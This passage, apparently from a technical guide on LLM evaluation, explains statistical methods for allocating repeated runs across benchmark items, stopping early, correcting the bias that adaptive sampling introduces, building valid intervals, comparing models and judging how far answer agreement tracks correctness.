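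In another simulation, two judge models rated 100 responses from 1 to 5. The goal was to estimate how many responses would get a 5 from a judge more than 75% of the time. The researchers drew the ratings from probabilities in each judge's output, so they knew the true number. One version of the method, which treated the five ratings as separate categories, needed 81–88% fewer runs than uniform repetition. With 20 runs per response, its 90% intervals contained the true number in 98–100% of simulations.

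A different version assumed that each rating comes from a hidden quality score with a bell-shaped distribution, which the judge converts to a whole number. The judge Gemma-4-31B's ratings of some responses violated this assumption because they were mostly at the two ends of the scale. The intervals should have contained the true number 90% of the time but did so in only 13–23% of simulations. Adaptive selection made the problem worse by concentrating runs on these uncertain responses, so the intervals narrowed around a wrong value sooner than under uniform repetition. For this target, the evaluator can avoid the risk by counting a 5 as a pass and any other rating as a failure.

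### Keeping every item's error small

Sometimes an evaluator needs an accurate score for every item, such as when a developer uses a judge's ratings of individual responses to train another model. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) address this case by trying to minimize the largest error on any item. This aim differs from finding the item with the lowest pass rate.

If the variances are known, their rule gives the next run to the item with the largest

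σ²/n,

where σ² is the within-item variance and n is the number of runs so far. This is the square of the item's standard error, so the rule always works on the least precise estimate. It ends with nearly equal standard errors, which requires runs in proportion to the variance, whereas Neyman allocation uses the standard deviation. The table compares the two on the earlier benchmark with pass rates of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5.

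| Division of 30 runs | Runs on B and C | Standard error of B | Standard error of C | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform repetition | 10 and 10 | 9.5 points | 15.8 points | 6.1 points |
| By standard deviation (Neyman) | 11.2 and 18.8 | 8.9 points | 11.5 points | 4.9 points |
| By variance | 7.9 and 22.1 | 10.6 points | 10.6 points | 5.0 points |

Dividing runs among items in proportion to their variance lowers the largest standard error from 11.5 to 10.6 points, with almost no loss of precision in the mean. For pass/fail scores, the additive version of the boosting-style update eventually divides the runs the same way, so it is better suited to reducing the largest standard error than to estimating the mean.

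Saha and colleagues also prove a limit on the largest error. For N items and B runs, the error on every item is, with a probability of at least 95% and ignoring rounding, no more than

√(2 ln(40N) × Σσ²/B).

For uniform repetition, the corresponding limit has N times the largest variance in place of Σσ². Adaptive allocation therefore helps most when a few items vary much more than the others, and doesn't help if all the variances are equal.

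In practice the variances are unknown, so the researchers' method, ROBIN-HOOD, starts with a warm-up that runs every item equally often. It then applies the same rule using an upper confidence bound, a deliberately high estimate of each variance that moves closer to the observed variance as runs accumulate.

Saha and colleagues tested ROBIN-HOOD on 1,000 responses from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano, rated each response 30 times for helpfulness, correctness, complexity and verbosity, and the simulations drew from these ratings. With 50,000 ratings in total, the largest error was 16% to 36% lower than under uniform repetition across the eight combinations of judge and quality. With 100,000 ratings, it was 4% to 29% lower. They conclude that their method needs about half as many ratings for the same error. ROBIN-HOOD with 50,000 ratings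 matched or beat uniform repetition with 100,000 in four of the eight combinations.

The warm-up takes about 20 ratings per response, or 40% of the smaller budget. Its length depends on a setting the researchers chose because it worked well in their experiments. In the example they show with a warm-up about half as long, ROBIN-HOOD had lost its advantage over uniform repetition by 50,000 ratings. One likely reason is that its upper bound is a multiple of the observed variance, so an item whose warm-up ratings all agree has a bound of zero and gets no more runs. A longer warm-up makes this less likely.

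Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, avoid the problem by adding a constant to every estimated standard deviation, so that no item appears to have zero variance. They also extend the approach to several judges with different prices. If c is the cost of a rating, each item's share of the budget should be proportional to

(cσ²)^(p/(p + 2)).

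The number p sets how much large errors count compared with small ones. With p = 2, the evaluator minimises the sum of the squared errors, and at equal prices the formula gives Neyman allocation. In the limit of large p, the exponent becomes 1, only the largest error matters, and the formula gives the variance rule used by Saha and colleagues.

Each item needs only one judge, the one with the lowest cσ² for that item. Suppose one judge costs 1 cent per rating and has a variance of 0.6, while another costs 5 cents and has a variance of 0.2. Five ratings from the first judge also cost 5 cents, and their average has a variance of 0.12, so the first judge is more precise for the same money.

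The method first collects a few ratings of every item from every judge, then spends the rest of the budget according to the formula. It calculates the final scores only from the later ratings, so chance variation in the early ratings, which influenced the allocation, doesn't carry over into the scores. In tests on simulated data and on HelpSteer2 with three equally priced judges, the method had a lower error than uniform allocation and came close to an oracle given the variances.

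On HelpSteer2, however, the error levelled off above zero. Lee and colleagues suggest that the judges' average ratings may differ from the consensus scores used as the truth. Their method assumes that all judges would give an item the same rating on average. If one judge is consistently lenient, more of its ratings will only make the wrong score look more precise. The method would even favour a judge that gave every response a 3, because its ratings would never vary.

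### Stopping early with optstop

optstop, an open-source tool released by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in August 2026, decides when to stop instead of which item to run next. The evaluator plans a full evaluation, and optstop cancels the runs that would add little.

Both stopping rules in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) use a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability if the statistical model is right. The default probability is 97%.

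- **Width:** stop when the interval is narrower than a chosen width. A width of 0.05 means about 2.5 percentage points on either side of the estimate.
- **Stabilisation:** stop when the interval has almost stopped narrowing. optstop fits a straight line to the most recent widths and checks that its slope is close to zero.

The stabilisation rule is for cases when reaching the chosen width would take too many runs. Intervals narrow roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so the slope approaches zero even for very noisy data. For example, going from 400 to 500 runs narrows an interval of 0.10 only to about 0.09. A result may therefore still be imprecise when this rule ends the runs, so the evaluator should report its interval width.

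optstop applies the rules to single items and to groups of items, such as all of one model's results on one task. When an item meets a rule, optstop cancels its remaining repeats. When a group does, optstop ends the whole group, including any items that haven't run yet. For groups it uses a hierarchical model, as Speculative Evaluation does.

With the default settings, the interval for a single pass/fail item narrows to a width of 0.05 only after about 58 identical passes. In a plan with ten runs per item, a 0.05 width rule would never end an item early, so the savings would have to come mainly from ending whole groups.

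optstop is more cautious when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a rare success may be what the evaluator is looking for. It multiplies the interval's width by 5 before comparing it with the chosen width, and it requires a slope five times closer to zero. An item that always fails then needs about 294 runs to meet the width rule instead of 58. If the model could in fact succeed 1% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one success would be 95% in 294 runs, compared with 44% in 58. The extra caution doesn't apply to a model that succeeds 5% of the time.

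Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, with three types of score and three levels of performance. Each setting had about 200 items and ten runs per item. All the planned runs took place, and optstop recorded when it would have stopped.

| Type of score | Benchmarks and models | Runs saved |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | MATH with GPT-3.5 Turbo; GPQA Diamond and MMLU with GPT-4o | 59–84% |
| Whole numbers from 0 to 10 | WritingBench with Claude Sonnet 4.5, at three limits on answer length | 57–92% |
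| Continuous | WritingBench with Claude Sonnet 4.5, at three limits on answer length | 93–97% |

On a scale from 0 to 1, the score at the stopping point differed from the full-run score by 0.006 on average and by at most 0.022. In a pooled analysis, the overall effect of stopping early was close to zero. Three of the nine settings, when analyzed separately, had too little data to show that the two scores were equivalent. No setting had a success rate below 1%, so this experiment didn't test the extra caution for rare successes.

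The stopping rules for whole-number scores depend on the most common score or on how spread out the scores are, not on the mean. An evaluator who reports the mean should therefore check its precision separately.

Part of the saving arises because the original plan had more runs than it needed. Pilditch notes that smaller plans leave less to save. By the earlier formula, a pass/fail benchmark with an average within-item variance of 0.1 needs about 750 runs for a 97% interval of width 0.05. A fixed plan with four runs on each of 200 items would be enough and would already save 60% of the 2,000 runs. The advantage of optstop is that the evaluator doesn't have to know the variance in advance.

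The largest savings also came from skipping items. With continuous scores, optstop stopped after 54 to 142 runs, so it skipped at least 58 of the 200 items. This is acceptable when the items are a sample of similar tasks and only the average matters, but not when the evaluator needs to check every item, as with a list of dangerous requests.

AISI's *Optimal stopping* recommends introducing the tool gradually. The evaluator first applies it to finished evaluations, then runs it alongside a full evaluation without letting it stop anything, and only then allows it to cancel runs.

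### What a narrow interval guarantees

optstop guarantees a narrow interval but not a correct one. In a simulation of pass/fail benchmarks whose items differed moderately in difficulty, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. An alternative statistical model did no better. Pilditch attributes the gap to the limited amount of data and warns that intervals may also be too narrow when performance is close to 0% or 100%. For a decision that depends on a small difference, the evaluator should treat the stated probability as optimistic.

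Checking the results repeatedly would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval, because the evaluator could stop whenever luck made the result look good. In a Bayesian analysis with fixed starting assumptions, the distribution for a pass rate depends only on the results so far, not on the reason for stopping. This is why both optstop and the method of Kher and colleagues can update their estimates throughout an evaluation. This doesn't strictly hold for optstop's estimates for single items, because their starting assumptions change with the data. A plain average of the collected scores can also still be biased.

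optstop also requires the items to run in random order, so that the early ones are typical of their group. Inspect, the AISI evaluation software that optstop works with, can shuffle the items but doesn't do so by default. Pilditch warns that choosing items adaptively can break this requirement and make the stopping decisions invalid.

For example, suppose a model always passes half the items in a group and passes each of the others 50% of the time, so the group's true mean is 0.75. A method that looks for unstable items would concentrate on the second half. If optstop ended the group before most of the stable items had run, the estimate would be too close to 0.5, and the interval could still be narrow. To combine such a method with optstop, an evaluator should run every item several times, in random order, before allowing optstop to end a group. To count items above a threshold, the evaluator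 can instead keep the greedy method and stop when that method's measure of uncertainty, Σ g(1 − g), is small enough.

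## Computing a score that uneven sampling has not biased

Once some items have had more runs than others, the share of all runs that passed no longer estimates the mean pass rate. In the three-item benchmark, the pass rates are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 and their mean is 0.80. After ten rounds, the boosting-style update gives the items about 0.6%, 3.9% and 95.5% of the draws. At those weights, the average over all runs tends toward

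0.006 × 1.0 + 0.039 × 0.9 + 0.955 × 0.5 = 0.52.

More runs would only bring the result closer to 0.52. Any rule that samples unstable items more often pulls this pooled average toward one half, making strong models look worse and weak models look better.

### Averaging within items or weighting each run

The simplest fix is to calculate each item's pass rate and then average those rates, so that every item counts equally however many runs it had. This requires at least one run per item, and with 30 draws at the weights above, item A would get none about 82% of the time. A pilot that runs every item at least once prevents this.

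If the benchmark is too large to run every item, the evaluator can weight each run by the inverse of its sampling probability. If an item has probability q of being drawn and there are N items, a run with score z counts as z/(Nq). The evaluator averages these values over all draws. An item contributes p/(Nq) on average when it is drawn, and this happens with probability q, so the q's cancel:

Σ q × p/(Nq) = (1/N) Σ p.

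The weighted score is unbiased even if the evaluator changes the sampling probabilities after each run, as long as each run's weight uses the probability that applied when the item was drawn. Every item must also have some chance of being drawn.

Unbiased estimates can still be very imprecise. At the ten-round weights, a pass on item A counts as 52 and a pass on item C as 0.35. With 30 runs the standard error is 80 percentage points, so the estimate is useless. A uniform floor of γ limits the error by capping every weight at 1/γ. A 20% floor caps the weights at 5, but the standard error is still 26 points.

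Most of that error comes from which items happen to be drawn. Item A always passes, yet it adds either nothing or a large number to the total. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, reduce this error by predicting each item's pass rate and weighting only the difference between the result and the prediction. Each draw then gives the estimate

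average prediction over all items + (z − prediction for the drawn item)/(Nq).

For example, suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items with an average prediction of 0.70, and the evaluator draws an item that had a prediction of 0.9 and a 0.002 probability of being drawn. A pass gives an estimate of 0.70 + 0.1/(1,000 × 0.002) = 0.75, and a failure gives 0.70 − 0.9/(1,000 × 0.002) = 0.25. Poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, because the second term corrects their errors on average. The predictions must come from earlier data, not from the result they are compared with.

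The table compares the methods on the three-item benchmark, with 30 runs and the ten-round weights plus a 20% floor.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all runs | 0.58 | 9.0 points |
| Inverse-probability weights | 0.80 | 26 points |
| The same weights, predicting 0.8 for every item | 0.80 | 8.6 points |
| The same weights, with exact predictions | 0.80 | 6.7 points |
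| Average within items first, with run counts fixed in the same proportions | 0.80 | 6.7 points |

Even a single rough prediction for all items removes most of the extra error. Without predictions, favouring unstable items is the wrong rule, because the weighted estimate varies least when each item's chance of being drawn is proportional to the square root of its pass rate. Inverse weighting is risky when an item has a small chance of being drawn and a score far from its prediction. If every item has pilot runs, averaging within items is usually safer.

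### When an item's results decide how many runs it gets

Averaging within items doesn't remove a second error, which arises when an item's own results determine its number of runs. Suppose the evaluator runs an item twice, adds two more runs only if the first two disagree, and then averages all the runs. There are three cases:

- Both runs pass, with probability p², and the estimate is 1.
- Both runs fail, with probability (1 − p)², and the estimate is 0.
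- The runs disagree, with probability 2p(1 − p). There is one pass so far, and two more runs add 2p passes on average, so the estimate averages (1 + 2p)/4.

Multiplying each estimate by its probability and adding the results gives

expected estimate = p² + 2p(1 − p)(1 + 2p)/4 = p + p(1 − p)(p − ½).

The last term is the bias. At a pass rate of 0.9 it is 0.09 × 0.4 = 0.036, so the estimate averages 0.936. At a pass rate of 0.1 it is −0.036, so the estimate averages 0.064. The bias is zero at a pass rate of 0.5 and largest near 0.21 and 0.79, where its size is 4.8 percentage points.

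The bias arises because the extra runs correct only some of the errors. For example, an item with a pass rate of 0.9 might be run twice at first. If both runs pass, the estimate of 1 is too high, but the item gets no extra runs that could lower it. If the runs disagree, the estimate of 0.5 is too low, and the extra runs usually raise it.

Adding items doesn't reduce this bias. On a benchmark of 500 items, each with a pass rate of 0.9, the mean score would have a standard error of 0.7 points and a bias of 3.6 points, so an ordinary 95% interval would almost always exclude the true value. On a benchmark with both easy and hard items, the upward and downward biases partly cancel.

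Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a general formula for the bias of an item's average:

bias = −covariance(average, number of runs)/expected number of runs.

In the example, high averages tend to come with few runs. The covariance between the two is −0.085, and dividing its magnitude by the expected number of runs, 2.36, gives 0.036 again.

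The direction of the bias depends on the rule that decides when to run an item again. Shin and colleagues show that an average is too low if good results lead to more runs of the same item, and too high if good results end the experiment early. In an extreme case, where a task is repeated until the model first succeeds, a true pass rate of 10% produces an observed pass rate of 26% on average. Clinical trials have the same problem. In simulations from *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (2022), with three assumed treatment effects, trials that stopped early estimated the effect at 0.19 to 0.21 on average, compared with 0.09 to 0.13 for trials that continued.

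The bias can shrink as runs accumulate. *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019) gives conditions under which the average still converges to the true value. But adaptive resampling leaves many items with only a few runs, and the bias is largest for those items.

### Combining the pilot with fresh runs

The repair is to average the pilot runs and the later runs separately, then combine the two averages with a weight w chosen in advance:

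estimate = w × pilot average + (1 − w) × later average.

The pilot's results may determine the number of later runs, but each later run is independent of the pilot and passes with probability p. The average of the later runs therefore has expected value p however many there are, and so does the combined estimate if w, the weight on the pilot average, is fixed in advance. *Conditional Estimation in Two-stage Adaptive Designs* (Broberg and Miller, 2016) discusses this method for clinical trials that change their sample size partway through. If w depends on the pilot's results, the bias equals the covariance between w and the pilot average. A plain average over all runs has this bias because it weights the pilot by its share of the runs, which changes with the pilot's results.

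For example, suppose the evaluator runs each item twice, then once more if the results agree or three more times if they disagree. At a pass rate of 0.9, a plain average of the runs has an expected value of 0.919. With w fixed at 0.5, the expected value is exactly 0.9. The weight of 0.5 is the two pilot runs divided by four, the average of the two possible totals (three and five). Broberg and Miller cite this way of choosing the weight from earlier work.

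The fixed weight makes the estimate somewhat less precise. In this example, the variance of the item's estimate is about 16% higher than if the same average number of runs had been fixed in advance, because a single later run often counts for half of the estimate. The method is worth using only if moving runs between items reduces variance by more than the fixed weight increases it.

Every item also needs at least one later run, so Speculative Evaluation guarantees one. *Enhancing single-arm phase II trials by inclusion of matched control patients* (2020) describes an estimator that uses fixed weights if a trial continues and the first-stage result alone if it stops. In the earlier example with two runs or four, this estimator also gives 0.936, because the weight on the pilot is 1 when the pilot runs agree and 0.5 when they don't. An evaluator can instead score only the later runs, as Lee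 and colleagues do, but this wastes the pilot data.

Methods that choose an item after every run have no separate second stage. Inverse weighting with predictions still works if they draw items at random with known probabilities. A greedy rule that always picks the top-ranked item gives every other item a probability of zero, so the evaluator would also have to draw some items at random for the weighting to work.

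### What different intervals assume

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors. It is reliable if the evaluator fixes the number of runs in advance, looks at the result once and has enough data for the errors to be roughly normal.

With a Bayesian interval, the evaluator can stop early and can also use the results so far to choose which items get more runs. But the interval's starting distribution has to resemble the real pass rates. Suppose a model always passes every item on a benchmark of 500, and each item has four runs. If the evaluator starts each item separately from a uniform distribution, each item's estimated pass rate is 5/6, and the 95% interval for the benchmark mean is about 0.82 to 0.85, although the true mean is 1. A shared distribution estimated from all the items would largely avoid this error. Even then, the interval is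 not guaranteed to contain the true score with the stated probability, as optstop's simulations showed.

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one computed after each run. The chance that all of them contain the true value is at least 95%, so the evaluator can stop at any time and for any reason. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) constructs such sequences for a benchmark's mean pass rate under adaptive sampling.

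One of their methods uses imaginary bets. For each possible value of the mean, such as 0.70, a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets before each run on whether the weighted result will be above or below 0.70. If the true mean is 0.70, the bets are fair, so the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator rules out every value whose gambler has reached 20 units, and the values that remain form the interval.

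Uneven sampling makes these intervals narrow more slowly. An item with a small chance of being drawn can produce a very large weighted result, so the gambler must bet less to avoid going into debt. For a candidate mean of 0.8, the largest safe bet that the result will be higher is 0.56 under uniform sampling, but it could be as low as 0.17 with a 20% floor. In a preliminary version of their paper, Hsu and Shekhar report that uniform sampling sometimes gave narrower intervals than their adaptive rules in tests on synthetic data.

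| Interval | Main assumptions | Can the evaluator stop at any time? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidence interval | Run counts fixed in advance, enough data | No |
| Bayesian interval | A realistic starting distribution and model of the responses | Yes, if those assumptions hold |
| Confidence sequence for adaptive sampling | Known draw probabilities, all above zero | Yes |

Not every confidence sequence allows adaptive sampling. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) describes one for leaderboards that identified the top three models using 6.2% of a full MMLU evaluation, but its guarantee doesn't cover adaptive choice of items. *CELEUS* (2026) combines intervals that are valid at any time with adaptive sampling that favours items whose results are likely to differ most from predictions.

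### Factorized Active Querying

Ordinary confidence intervals can also work with adaptive sampling if the evaluator weights the runs correctly and fixes the total number of runs in advance. Wu and colleagues show this for Factorized Active Querying (FAQ), a method that chooses which questions to ask a new model based on how earlier models answered them.

FAQ learns a list of numbers for each model and question from past results, and uses them to predict the chance of a correct answer. Early on, it favours questions that would improve its predictions for the new model. Later, it uses Neyman's standard-deviation rule to favour questions whose predicted answers are least certain. Throughout, it spreads a small share of the sampling probability evenly over all questions, and a 5% share worked well in most settings. It computes the final score with the prediction-corrected formula above, so the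 score is unbiased even if the predictions are poor.

The researchers tested FAQ on two benchmarks, with 12,032 and 9,574 questions, using results from about 4,400 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They used the older half of the models as historical data and the newer half as test models. FAQ used between 2.5% and 25% of the questions, and the researchers repeated each evaluation with 100 random seeds per model.

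The 95% intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time, falling short by less than one percentage point with the smallest budgets. When the researchers grouped the models at one budget by how well FAQ predicted their answers at the start, the intervals contained the true score between 94.6% and 94.8% of the time in every group. With a complete history, uniform sampling would have needed four to five times as many questions as FAQ to produce equally narrow intervals. With only 0.1% of the history, FAQ had a small advantage over the best alternative at most budgets.

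FAQ sometimes draws the same question twice, which seems wasteful. When Wu and colleagues excluded questions already asked but left the formula unchanged, the intervals missed the true score much too often at medium and large budgets. The probabilities in the weights no longer matched those used to draw the questions. An evaluator who wants to run each item at most once needs different weights, such as those in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021). For draw m out of M from a benchmark of N items, the weight is

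1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1).

With uniform sampling, every weight is 1. If the evaluator plans ten draws from 100 items and the first item drawn had a 5% chance of being picked, five times the uniform chance, its weight is 0.27. If it had a 0.2% chance, its weight is 4.6. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) warns that badly chosen early probabilities can leave large weights that make the final estimate much noisier.

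FAQ's results concern which questions to ask, not how often to repeat them. The researchers had one stored result per model and question, so drawing a question again returned the same result. Their intervals therefore cover the score from one pass through the benchmark, not the mean pass rate over repeated runs. The estimate is still provably unbiased with fresh runs, because the expected result of a fresh run on a question is p, but the researchers didn't test the intervals in that case.

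### The winner's curse

Choosing the best result also introduces bias, even if each result is unbiased on its own. If ten prompts are equally good and their scores are independent, each with a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. Likewise, the lowest pass rate reported among many items will be too low on average.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for automatic searches over prompts. Its method, SIREN, takes a fixed shortlist of prompts and a set of items that the search didn't use. It splits the items in half ten times. Each time, it uses one half to set a weight for each prompt and the other half to measure the weighted score. It then averages the ten results.

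The tests used eleven open models, two search methods, and the mathematics and law questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The best prompt's score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's average was within 0.2 points of the reference value.

This gap exaggerates the winner's curse because the reference value was the score of SIREN's weighted mixture of prompts, not the best prompt's score. The weights were almost equal in the main experiments. For example, prompts scoring 0.40 and 0.30 would get weights of 52% and 48%. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the typical error was 0.22 points for reporting the best prompt's score and 0.24 for SIREN. Most of the gap therefore came from the difference between the two targets. Their controlled simulations did show that the best score becomes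 more inflated as the search covers more prompts.

In adaptive resampling, an evaluator who singles out an item or a prompt because of its score should measure it again with fresh runs. To make a claim about how a prompt will perform on new questions, the evaluator also needs fresh items.

### Comparing two models

Allocating runs separately for each model can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose model X has pass rates of 100% and 50% on two items, while model Y has a pass rate of 70% on both. X's average pass rate is 75%, higher than Y's 70%. Neyman allocation assigns all of X's runs to the second item and splits Y's runs equally. If the evaluator then averages over all runs, X scores 50% and Y scores 70%.

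With a shared allocation, both models get the same number of runs on each item. To estimate the difference between their means, each item's runs should be proportional to

√(variance of X's score + variance of Y's score).

This gives 40% of the runs to the first item and 60% to the second. The averages over all runs become 70.2% for X and 70.0% for Y, so X is ahead again, but by only 0.2 points. Averaging within items first restores the full difference of 5 points. A shared allocation ensures that two models with the same pass rates have the same expected score, but the other corrections are still needed.

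Running both models on the same drawn items helps most when the evaluator draws items at random and uses inverse weights. Suppose both models have the pass rates from the three-item benchmark, and the evaluator uses the ten-round weights with a 20% floor and no predictions. If each model gets 30 separate draws, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 36 points. Using the same draws for both models and weighting the difference between their results reduces the standard error to 9.5 points, because an unusual draw affects both scores equally.

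Letting results decide the run counts can also distort a comparison between two models. Under the earlier rule of two or four runs, pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1 appear as 0.936 and 0.064, so an 80-point difference becomes 87 points. If both models get the extra runs whenever either one's results disagree, the difference is still about 86 points. Combining the pilot and later runs with a fixed weight removes the bias.

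Even a fair comparison can be too noisy to identify the best option. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 prompts with three small models. They tested every prompt on the same questions and drew a new set of questions for each of five random seeds. With one model and 200 MMLU questions, each seed produced a different best prompt.

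### What to report

Readers can judge an adaptive score only if they know how the evaluator distributed the runs and combined the results. The table lists what a report should state, with an example for a benchmark of 200 items.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | Mean pass rate on these 200 items, with equal weight for each |
| Allocation rule | Four pilot runs per item, then Neyman allocation using shrunken variance estimates |
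| Runs per item | 4 pilot runs and between 3 and 40 later runs, with the full list attached |
| Uniform floor | Three later runs per item, or 25% of the 2,400 later runs |
| Stopping rule | A fixed total of 3,200 runs, with no early stopping |
| Estimator and interval | 0.25 × pilot average + 0.75 × later average for each item, with the weights fixed in advance, then the mean over items with a 95% confidence interval |
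| Seeds | The seeds used to choose items and generate responses, and the results for each seed if the evaluator repeated the whole procedure |

The evaluator should also publish a log of every run's item, stage and score. If items were drawn at random, the log should include the probability of drawing that item in each run. Other researchers could then recalculate the score with a different estimator.

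## What can be done without ground-truth labels

An evaluator needs scored runs to compute any of these scores, and scoring a run usually requires a ground-truth label, a trusted record of the correct answer or verdict. Some checks don't need a label, such as a program that tests whether a response is valid JSON. But for many tasks only an expert can supply the label, and for some nobody can.

An evaluator without labels can still decide which items to run again, because that depends on how much the answers vary. Estimating accuracy does require labels. Suppose a model gives the same answers to 100 yes/no questions in every run. Its accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100% depending on the answer key, and more runs wouldn't narrow that range.

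Repeated runs can reveal some wrong answers. If a question has one correct answer and two runs disagree, at least one of them is wrong. But the disagreement doesn't show which one, and if the model makes the same error in every run, there is no disagreement.

### Why scores vary no more than answers

As noted earlier, a fixed scoring rule gives two runs with the same answer the same score. The scores can therefore differ only when the answers differ, so

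score instability ≤ answer instability.

For pass/fail scores, this means that 2p(1 − p) is at most 1 − Σq², where q is the share of each answer. The within-item variance is half the score instability, so it is at most half the answer instability. This limit also holds for graded scores between 0 and 1, because their variance is half the average squared difference between two scores, and no squared difference can exceed 1.

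In the earlier example, a model gave answer X in 60% of runs, Y in 30% and Z in 10%, so its answer instability was 0.54. Its score instability is 0.48 if X is correct, 0.42 if Y is correct, 0.18 if Z is correct and 0 if all three are wrong. Without a label, the evaluator knows only that the score instability is at most 0.54.

A perfectly stable item needs no more runs for the benchmark mean, but an unstable one may or may not need them. If an item has a single correct answer, the difference is

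answer instability − score instability = (1 − p)²(1 − C),

where C is the probability that two wrong answers are the same. The right-hand side is the probability that both runs are wrong in different ways. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so C is 1 and the two instabilities are equal. On such questions, an evaluator can use Neyman allocation just as well without labels. In the earlier multiplication example, every answer was wrong in a new way, so p and C were both 0 and none of the answer instability affected the score.

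The bound also limits the run noise in a benchmark score before anyone has labelled an item. Putting half the answer instability in place of p(1 − p) in the earlier formula gives

variance of the benchmark mean ≤ (1/N²) Σ (answer instability)/(2n).

For 500 items with four runs each and an average answer instability of 0.20, the standard error of the score is at most 0.7 percentage points. The evaluator could calculate this limit without knowing the score.

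The proof fails if the same answer can get different scores. For a model judge that is randomly wrong 5% of the time, as in the earlier example, the limit rises to the answer instability plus 0.10. Software tests that sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the code also raise the limit.

The evaluator must also compare everything the scorer reads. If the scorer marks the working as well as the final answer, two runs with the same final answer can get different marks. Grouping answers by meaning causes a similar problem if it merges "1998" with "1 October 1998" and the scorer accepts only the full date.

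### Models that repeat the same wrong answer

The main objection to treating agreement as a sign of correctness is that a model can be consistently wrong. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *When Models Hesitate*. They ran 130 prompts five times each on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and took the most common answer as final. All five answers agreed in 421 of the 520 prompt-model pairs, and 40 of those answers (9.5%) were wrong. The most common answer was wrong in 61 of the other 99 pairs (62%). Disagreement was therefore a strong warning sign, but 40% of all errors occurred where the five answers agreed.

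AUROC is the usual measure of how well a signal detects errors. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is less stable than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5. It ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By type of prompt, it was 0.66 for multiple-choice questions, 0.68 for school arithmetic and 0.96 for instructions that restrict the form of the response, such as avoiding digits.

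The last figure is less impressive than it looks. A program checked each response against the rule, and Arana and colleagues measured score instability, which is how often the program's result changed. An AUROC of 0.96 also implies that at most 2 of the 30 errors on these prompts were stable, so more than half of the 71 errors on the other questions must have been stable.

Other studies made similar measurements on harder or more specialised questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compares eight candidate answers to each medical question, and *Confidently Wrong* (2026) does the same for each question in FinQA, a financial benchmark. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 responses that 53 people on a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 responses to each question. The table includes his results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level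 science questions with four options each. In that row, "stable" means that at least 80% of the responses agreed. In the other rows, it means that all of them did.

| Source | Questions and model | Share of answers that were stable | Share of stable answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arana and colleagues | Three types of prompt, four models | 81% | 9.5% |
| *Unanimously Wrong* | MedQA | 59% | 13% |
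| *Confidently Wrong* | FinQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | about 14% |
| *Unanimously Wrong* | MedMCQA | 55% | 22% |
| *Confidently Wrong* | FinQA, Qwen3-8B | 82% | about 23% |
| Ding | GPQA Diamond, GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% |
| *Unanimously Wrong* | MedXpertQA, expert-level medicine | 29% | 79% |

The error rate among stable answers ranges from under 10% to nearly 80%, so there is no fixed way to convert agreement into accuracy. Assuming from the first row that about 90% of stable answers are right would greatly overestimate their accuracy on MedXpertQA. The share of errors that are stable also varies by model. On FinQA, it was nearly two thirds for Qwen3-8B but only about an eighth for Llama-3.1-8B.

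Ding found a positive but weak link between agreement and correctness. The rank correlation (1 for identical order, 0 for no relationship) was between 0.20 and 0.59 for every combination of model, prompt and benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, an average of 89% of GPT-4.1's responses to a question agreed, but the most common answer was right for only 48% of questions. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, the figures were 82% and 52%. Ranking the two models by agreement would therefore put GPT-4.1 ahead, although it was no more accurate.

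GPT-4.1 is an old model, and it answered these questions without being asked to reason step by step. A few of the questions also seem to have wrong answer keys, which exaggerates the error rates. In a smaller check on 48 GPQA questions, with ten responses each, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of the high-agreement answers were wrong.

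Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the content of GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer stayed the same in every order on only 35% of them, compared with 56% for GPT-4.1. Shuffling can therefore expose answers that look stable only because the model tends to pick a certain letter. As with paraphrases, averaging over several orders gives a different score from the published benchmark's.

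### Larger models and reasoning models

Consistent errors don't seem to disappear as models grow. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as consistent if the model's temperature-0 answer was wrong and 15 further samples all had the same meaning. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Inconsistent errors were much rarer in the larger models, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

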